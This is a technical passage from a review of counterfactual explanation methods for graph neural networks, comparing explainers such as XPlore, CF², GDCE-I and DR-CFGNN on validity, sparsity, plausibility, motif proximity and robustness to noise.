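### How much feature edits add in XPlore

XPlore, the method of De Sanctis and colleagues, can insert and delete edges as well as edit features. It applies a single weight, β, to the combined edge and feature distance, so it has no equivalent of α.

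De Sanctis and colleagues used whole-graph classification to test versions of XPlore that allow different edits. One version can only switch features off, while another can multiply them by any number. The table shows the percentage of predictions that each version flipped.

| Dataset | Deletions only (CF-GNNExplainer) | XPlore, edges only | XPlore, edges and switching features off | XPlore, edges and scaling features |
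|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 30.3 |
| BBBP | 22.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 79.8 |
| Proteins | 16.4 | 17.1 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Fingerprint | 24.5 | 26.1 | 98.2 | 94.7 |
| Tree-Cycles | 50.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 100.0 |

On AIDS, Proteins and Fingerprint, editing features raises validity a great deal, while inserting edges raises it very little. On Tree-Cycles, edge edits alone flip nearly every prediction, but validity falls to 65.6% when XPlore can also switch features off. Every edge-only counterfactual is still permitted, so the extra options must have led the search away from flips it would otherwise have found.

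XPlore edits features by multiplying them, so a feature that equals 0 stays at 0. The method can therefore remove a word or an atom type but never introduce one. CF-GNNExplainer has the same problem with missing edges. If all five nodes in the example had feature 0, no scaling could change the average, while adding 0.6 to each would flip the prediction. COMBINEX adds its changes to the features, and it flips the prediction for every AIDS molecule. The two studies trained different models, so the form of the edit may explain only part of the difference in their results.

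For node classification, De Sanctis and colleagues report that XPlore's validity is 62.3 percentage points higher than CF-GNNExplainer's, averaged over the classes of five datasets. The model for one of these datasets, Twitter, has 1,323 classes and an accuracy of only 3.4%, so flipping its predictions is weak evidence that an explainer is good.

### More edits than edges

XPlore flips every prediction on five of the whole-graph datasets, and its sparsity score on each is above 1. De Sanctis and colleagues define sparsity as the number of changes divided by the number of "structural features". Their results are consistent with counting both nodes and edges as structural features. For example, deleting all 27 edges of a 28-node tree would score 27/(28 + 27) = 0.491, which is CF²'s score on Tree-Cycles.

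The results also suggest that the count includes half an edit for each node's self-edge. CF-GNNExplainer's score on the same dataset is 0.745, or (27 + 14)/55. Using this formula and the average graph sizes gives a rough estimate of how many edges XPlore changed:

| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Reported sparsity | Estimated edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 28 | 2.708 | 140 |
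| BA-Shapes | 64 | 7.600 | 940 |
| BZR (molecules) | 38 | 6.595 | 470 |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 62 | 2.394 | 210 |
| MSRC (segmented images) | 198 | 5.059 | 1,360 |

Fingerprint probably belongs in this group too. Its score is 0.872, but by the same estimate XPlore changed about eight edges in graphs that average six edges.

A BA-Shapes graph with 64 nodes has 2,016 possible edges, so XPlore changed almost half of them. The noisy starting point described earlier would produce about the same number of changes, so the search probably failed to remove most of the edges it began with.

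Large edits are not always necessary. On MSRC, a baseline that changes edges at random flips 95.7% of the predictions with a sparsity of 0.027, or at most about seven edits per graph. RSGG-CE flips all of them, but with larger edits (a sparsity of 0.368).

De Sanctis and colleagues prove that the total change to the edge and feature masks is at most Δ/β, where Δ is the largest possible fall in the prediction loss. With two classes, the loss can fall by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 before the prediction flips. With β = 0.5, the value they use, the total change could therefore be at most 1.39, far too little to edit hundreds of edges. However, the proof assumes that the search ends with a lower loss than that of the unedited graph. The actual search starts from a noisy graph and can return a graph that flips the prediction but has a much higher loss.

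One way to prevent this is to restrict in advance which edges can be added. C2Explainer, which Ma, Takigawa and Yamamoto introduced in 2025, also learns a mask over edges, but Villia and colleagues note that it can add only edges from a predefined larger graph. In a citation network, that graph could leave out links from old papers to newer ones. Zhang and colleagues list C2Explainer among the methods that can edit both edges and features, but their test of it limited and counted edge edits, so it doesn't measure what the feature edits contribute.

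### Feature edits when the class depends on structure

XPlore also flips every prediction on Tree-Grid, but with a sparsity of only 0.248. These graphs average 64 nodes and 65 edges, so counting half an edit for each self-edge gives 32/129 = 0.248. Since this accounts for the whole score, the flips must come from feature edits alone, without any real change to the edges.

The true class of a Tree-Grid graph depends on whether it contains a grid. A counterfactual that changes only node features shows that the model also responds to feature values, which have nothing to do with the class, but it cannot identify which part of the grid the model relied on.

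Features that describe the graph's structure cause a related problem. In the TRIANGLES dataset, the model has to count the triangles in a graph, and each node's features record its number of edges. XPlore's validity rises from 39.9% with edge edits alone to 100% when it can also scale the features. But an edited node's features may then no longer match its number of edges, which could never occur in the dataset.

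## Can a valid and sparse counterfactual still fail to explain the model?

A counterfactual can flip a prediction with a single edit and still be a poor guide to how the model usually decides. Attackers look for the same kind of edit to create adversarial examples, which closely resemble normal inputs but make the model predict the wrong class, such as a picture of a turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. If a counterfactual edit exploits a similar weakness, it may reveal only a local quirk of the trained weights.

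Under one definition, an adversarial example must produce a wrong prediction, while a counterfactual only has to produce a different one. Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, attribute this distinction to Freiesleben and note that other authors consider the two formally equivalent. The distinction does not help much in a citation network, because deleting a citation never changes a paper's actual topic. Every counterfactual that flips a correctly classified Cora paper is therefore also an adversarial example. In the loan example, by contrast, a fourth connection does make Alice eligible, so the new prediction is correct.

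The main reply to the objection is that a flip is a fact about the model, whatever the purpose of the search that found it, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on the edited graph. A quirk may also be what a developer needs to find. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that misclassifies a paper as theoretical mathematics until someone links the paper to an award-winning AI paper. That counterfactual could expose missing data or the model's overreliance on a few nodes.

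The objection and the reply concern different claims. "Deleting v–a flips this prediction" is about one graph and can be checked by running the model. "The model puts v in class 1 because of a" is broader, since it suggests that deleting v–a should also flip the prediction in very similar graphs. In the five-node example, if v first loses its edge to d, deleting v–a only lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.667, and v stays in class 1. Deleting both v–a and v–b flips the prediction with or without the edge to d, so an explanation that holds in both graphs needs one more edit than the smallest counterfactual.

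### Attack methods as explainers

Validity and size may not be enough to identify a good explanation, because methods designed to attack a model can do better on them than explainers. Mohammadi and colleagues compared five counterfactual explainers with two attack methods. For node classification, they ran the attack Nettack on BA-Shapes and let it delete only edges within three hops of the target, to match CF² and CF-GNNExplainer. When the number of deletions was small, Nettack flipped a larger share of the predictions than either explainer.

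The attack did worse on whole graphs. On Mutagenicity, GCFExplainer beat Meta Attack on coverage (the share of graphs with a counterfactual within a set distance) and cost (the distance to that counterfactual).

The node result covers only one synthetic dataset, but Zhang and colleagues ran tests that support the same conclusion. They let Nettack add edges as well as delete them, and allowed every method up to five edits. The table also gives their plausibility score (explained below), where higher is better.

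| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer: flipped / edits / plausibility | Nettack: flipped / edits / plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49% / 1.70 / 0.64 | 53% / 5 / 0.13 |
| BA-Shapes | 64% / 1.33 / 0.57 | 64% / 5 / 0.22 |
| Tree-Cycles | 49% / 1.95 / 0.34 | 58% / 5 / 0.27 |
| Loan decisions | 45% / 1.35 / 0.53 | 34% / 5 / 0.24 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 45% / 1.56 / 0.66 | 86% / 5 / 0.58 |

Nettack matches or beats CF-GNNExplainer on validity in four of the five datasets. Nettack always uses its whole budget, so the table does not show how many edits each flip needed.

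An attack that flips the prediction with fewer edits than an explainer has solved the stated problem better, but this doesn't prove that the explainer's counterfactual reflects only a quirk of the model. These results do mean that high validity and few edits can't establish whether a counterfactual reflects something general about the model. Researchers have proposed several further checks for this.

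### Does a second model agree?

Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) argue in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* that a faithful counterfactual should be plausible, meaning that it resembles the data and obeys the rules of the domain. They also argue that most graphs close to the counterfactual should have the new class, so that the edit clearly crosses the decision boundary.

In the five-node example, the second requirement conflicts with sparsity. Four graphs differ from each counterfactual by restoring or deleting one of v's original edges. If the counterfactual deletes only v–a, just two of these four graphs are in class 0, but if it deletes both v–a and v–b, all four are. A counterfactual with no redundant edits can never get a perfect score here, because undoing any one of its edits returns the graph to its original class. Requiring only a majority is less strict, but it still favours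 edits beyond the minimum.

Bechtoldt and Bender cannot test all nearby graphs, so they train a second model to imitate the first and check whether the counterfactual flips its prediction too:

non-adversarial rate = (flips that also work on the second model) / (all flips)

Their experiments cover only whole-graph classification. Their own explainer, GDCE-I, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs step by step. It records the noise that would reproduce the original graph, then replays part of the process with a different target class. It can change atom and bond types as well as add and delete edges. These are the results on Mutagenicity with a GCN. Bechtoldt and Bender define edge sparsity as the share of edges kept, with a minimum of 0. The table instead gives the share changed, which they report as 1.390 for C2Explainer:

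| Explainer | Graphs flipped | Non-adversarial rate | Graphs flipped in both models | Share of edges changed | Flipped in both and a valid molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 0.820 | 51.0% | 0.604 | 50.8% |
| C2Explainer | 68.8% | 0.811 | 55.8% | 1.390 | 0.2% |
| XPlore | 92.2% | 0.635 | 58.6% | 0.387 | 5.0% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 0.957 | 13.2% | 0.403 | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 0.913 | 88.6% | 0.343 | 74.4% |

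XPlore flips the prediction on 30 percentage points more graphs than CF², but its lead falls to about 8 points when the flip must also hold for the second model. D4Explainer has the highest non-adversarial rate, but that rate is calculated only on the 14% of graphs it flipped.

Larger edits do not reliably transfer better. C2Explainer makes more edge edits than the original graph has edges, and its rate is no higher than CF²'s. GDCE-I changes fewer edges than any other method in the table and has the second-highest rate.

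GDCE-I, however, shows some sign of a trade-off. Bechtoldt and Bender varied how strongly the diffusion model steers towards the target class. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the share of graphs flipped rose from 74.0% to 99.8%, and the share of edges changed fell from 39.4% to 27.4%. But the non-adversarial rate also fell, from 0.944 to 0.896, as did the share of flips that were valid molecules, from 85% to 78%. The fall in the non-adversarial rate is about the size of the variation between runs at the weakest setting, so it is weaker evidence than the other changes.

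The check can detect flips that depend on one model's particular weights, but it misses quirks that both models share. Results on the Benzene dataset, where the true class depends only on whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, suggest that this happens. With a model that also takes bond types as input, GDCE-I flipped the prediction for about 474 of 500 molecules, and the second model's predictions matched for all but about 5 of them. But only 86.4% of the counterfactuals that were valid molecules had gained or lost a ring as they should have. At least 143 were valid molecules, so at least about 19 left the true class unchanged, and at least 14 of those must have flipped both models' predictions.

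The check can also reject useful information. If a bank wants to know why its own model refused an applicant, an edit that flips only that model's prediction is still relevant. The non-adversarial rate is better for testing whether an explanation reflects what models tend to learn from the data than for testing whether it is true of one model.

### Edits near a known cause

Synthetic datasets allow a more direct check, because researchers know which part of the graph, called the motif, determines the true class. Villia and colleagues measure motif proximity, the share of edge edits that touch the motif. For node classification, they apply it only to target nodes inside a motif.

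| Explainer | Motif proximity on Tree-Cycles | Motif proximity on BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| D4Explainer | 0.723 | 0.637 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.589 | 0.635 |

Each of CF-GNNExplainer's counterfactuals on Tree-Cycles deletes only one edge, and about 41% of these deletions leave the cycle intact. In those cases, the target node is still in a cycle, but the model no longer predicts that it is. These counterfactuals are valid and as small as possible, but they are also adversarial examples in the usual sense.

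A low score can come from a poor explainer or from a model that learned the wrong pattern. If the model relies on edges outside the cycle, a counterfactual that deletes those edges describes the model correctly but can still score low. A high score can also be misleading, because any edit that touches a motif node counts toward it, including a new edge from the motif to an unrelated part of the graph.

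*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to whole graphs. Each graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes, 5 of them in the motif, and about 25% of the existing edges and 38% of the possible new ones touch the motif. RSGG-CE flips 96% of the predictions but scores 0.32, and GIST, another explainer that can add and delete edges, scores 0.27. Randomly placed edits would score about the same.

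The same paper gives some idea of what an explainer loses by keeping its edits near the motif. Its explainer, DR-CFGNN, first finds a subgraph that supports the current prediction and deletes edges only there. It then adds edges that a separate model rates as typical of the target class. The table compares the four versions of DR-CFGNN with a random baseline that tries small sets of edits until one works.

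| Dataset | Random: flipped / edits / motif proximity | DR-CFGNN: flipped / edits / motif proximity |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100% / 1 / 0.60 | 87–93% / 1.33–1.47 / 0.88–0.90 |
| BA-4Motifs | 100% / 1.24 / 0.65 | 71–78% / 1.53–1.66 / 0.87–0.94 |

DR-CFGNN keeps its edits much closer to the motif, but it flips fewer predictions and uses slightly more edits. Some of the predictions it fails to flip may require edits that don't touch the motif, while for others its search may have missed edits that do. An exhaustive search limited to edits that touch the motif would distinguish the two cases.

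Real datasets rarely have a known motif, but in chemistry a known cause of a property can partly substitute for one. Bechtoldt and Bender selected 116 molecules that the model had classified as mutagenic and that contained a nitro group attached to a benzene ring, a common cause of mutagenicity. GDCE-I flipped the model's prediction for 115 of them, and 93% of its counterfactuals altered this group. In one, it replaced the nitro group with a sulfur-based group and left the rest of the molecule unchanged.

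### Could the edited graph exist?

A counterfactual may also fail because nothing like it could occur in practice. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, call a counterfactual feasible if it respects the constraints of its domain. For example, a molecule must remain a valid molecule, and a network that is always connected must stay connected. Their benchmark includes four counterfactual explainers, and they found that such methods often break these constraints.

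Feasibility can require extra edits. In the five-node example, deleting v–a cuts a off from the rest of the graph. If the graph has to stay connected, no set of deletions is permitted, because every edge is the only link to one of the neighbours. The validity of a deletion-only explainer on this node therefore falls to 0. An explainer that can add edges could delete v–a and connect a to b. The one-layer model doesn't use the new edge when it classifies v, so the prediction still flips, but the counterfactual now has two edits.

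A graph can pass strict rules and still be unrealistic. Nearly all of the CF² counterfactuals on Mutagenicity that flipped both models also passed the test for valid molecules, which checks valence and bond types. But CF² deleted about 60% of the bonds. An average molecule in this dataset has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, so this would leave about 12 bonds and split the atoms into at least 18 separate pieces.

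Zhang and colleagues use a softer measure that does not need rules for each domain. It adds up two penalties over the nodes in the subgraph:

degree penalty = sum of |new degree − old degree| / (1 + old degree)

clustering penalty = sum of |new clustering − old clustering|

A node's clustering is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge. With the default weights, L = 1.5 × degree penalty + clustering penalty. The plausibility score is 2/(1 + e^L), so an unedited graph scores 1.

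Deleting v–a changes v's degree from 4 to 3 and a's from 1 to 0. The degree penalty is 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7, clustering stays at 0, and the plausibility score is 0.52. Deleting v–b as well lowers the score to 0.22. The score therefore tends to fall with every edit, realistic or not, which probably explains much of Nettack's low plausibility in the earlier table. This also conflicts with the robustness checks, because the second deletion lowers the score but makes the flip hold when v loses its edge to d.

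The measure can detect a sudden jump in a node's degree, but it doesn't use information about who the nodes represent. Zhang and colleagues mention that linking Alice to a billionaire would get her loan approved but would be implausible. Suppose the billionaire has 99 connections, a more realistic contact has 3, and neither link affects any triangles. The link to the billionaire scores 0.81 and the link to the more realistic contact scores 0.64, because one extra connection is a smaller relative change for someone who already has many. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties also don't account for rules such as the order in which papers appeared.

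The plausibility penalty did not seem to reduce the share of predictions that ATEX-CF flipped. On Cora, the method flipped 71% of predictions with an average of 1.62 edits. Without the penalty, it flipped 68% with an average of 1.57. Removing the penalty rules out no counterfactuals, so the lower validity without it must come from the search or from chance.

Chen, He and colleagues argue in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* that a changed prediction is ambiguous when the counterfactual lies far from the original graphs in an embedding space, where similar graphs should be close together. The edit may have removed something the model relied on, or the model may be reacting unpredictably to a kind of graph it never saw in training. In a two-dimensional plot for Tree-Grid, most of D4Explainer's counterfactuals lay away from the original graphs,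 while those from their own method, ICExplainer, lay closer.

Such plots can distort distances, so Chen and colleagues also compared the distributions of degrees, clustering and the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph). The last column is the sum of the three differences, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Explainer | Validity | Share of graph changed | Difference from originals |
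|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 0.578 | 0.132 | 0.161 |
| Tree-Cycles | D4Explainer | 0.905 | 0.107 | 0.140 |
| Tree-Cycles | ICExplainer | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Tree-Grid | CF² | 0.695 | 0.131 | 0.260 |
| Tree-Grid | D4Explainer | 0.883 | 0.273 | 0.218 |
| Tree-Grid | ICExplainer | 0.935 | 0.081 | 0.161 |

ICExplainer is best on all three measures here, so staying close to the data does not always mean fewer flipped predictions or larger edits. But these statistics describe whole collections of graphs, so a few impossible counterfactuals could go unnoticed. Some parts of the test are also easy to pass. For example, Tree-Cycles has almost no triangles and deletions cannot create any, so a deletion-only method automatically gets a good clustering score.

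None of these formulas measures whether people find the edited graph plausible or learn anything from it. Liu and colleagues asked ten people to rate explanations of Cora papers, but such ratings don't show whether a realistic counterfactual helps someone predict what the model will do next.

### Does the explanation survive a small change?

The remaining checks add noise to the original graph and run the explainer again. The completion-aware study by Villia, Gouidis and colleagues changes 4% of the edges and slightly alters the features of 4% of the nodes, which usually means one edge or one node. It reports two scores:

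- **Validity after noise:** among the graphs that had a counterfactual before, the share for which the explainer still finds one with the same change of class.
- **Edge consistency after noise:** the number of edits that appear in both explanations, divided by the number that appear in either.

The first score can be high even if the explainer returns completely different edits, so the second is useful too. RSGG-CE flipped 96% of the predictions on BA-2Motifs, but its edge consistency was only 0.047, so changing about one edge in the input led to an almost entirely new explanation. On the same dataset, edge consistency was 0.606 for CF² and 0.920 for DR-CFGNN.

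A correct explanation can still have low consistency. In the five-node graph, deleting any one of the edges v–a, v–b or v–c works equally well. An explainer that chose v–a before the noise and v–b afterwards would score 0, although both answers are correct. When an explainer returns several counterfactuals, the study keeps the best match, which reduces this problem but favours methods that return many.

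Validity after noise varied widely between datasets for most explainers, and some of the estimates are very uncertain. CF² flipped the prediction for about 1% of the 692 Twitter test graphs, or roughly seven. Even if all seven still had a counterfactual after the noise, the 95% confidence interval for validity would run from 0.65 to 1.

Stable explanations were sometimes much larger. On the BBBP molecules, GCFExplainer flipped every prediction with an average of 16.82 edits and had an edge consistency of 0.898. DR-CFGNN flipped around 80% of the predictions with about 3 edits and had an edge consistency of 0.790. CF² flipped 22% with 2.05 edits, and its edge consistency was 0.336. These averages cover different molecules, so they are only a rough guide to how much larger stable explanations are.

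Kosan and colleagues also found that noise affected every explainer they tested, factual and counterfactual. They point out that the explainers themselves can be unstable too. Many learn by gradient descent from a random starting point, so two runs on the same model and graph can return different edits. Those differences come entirely from the search.
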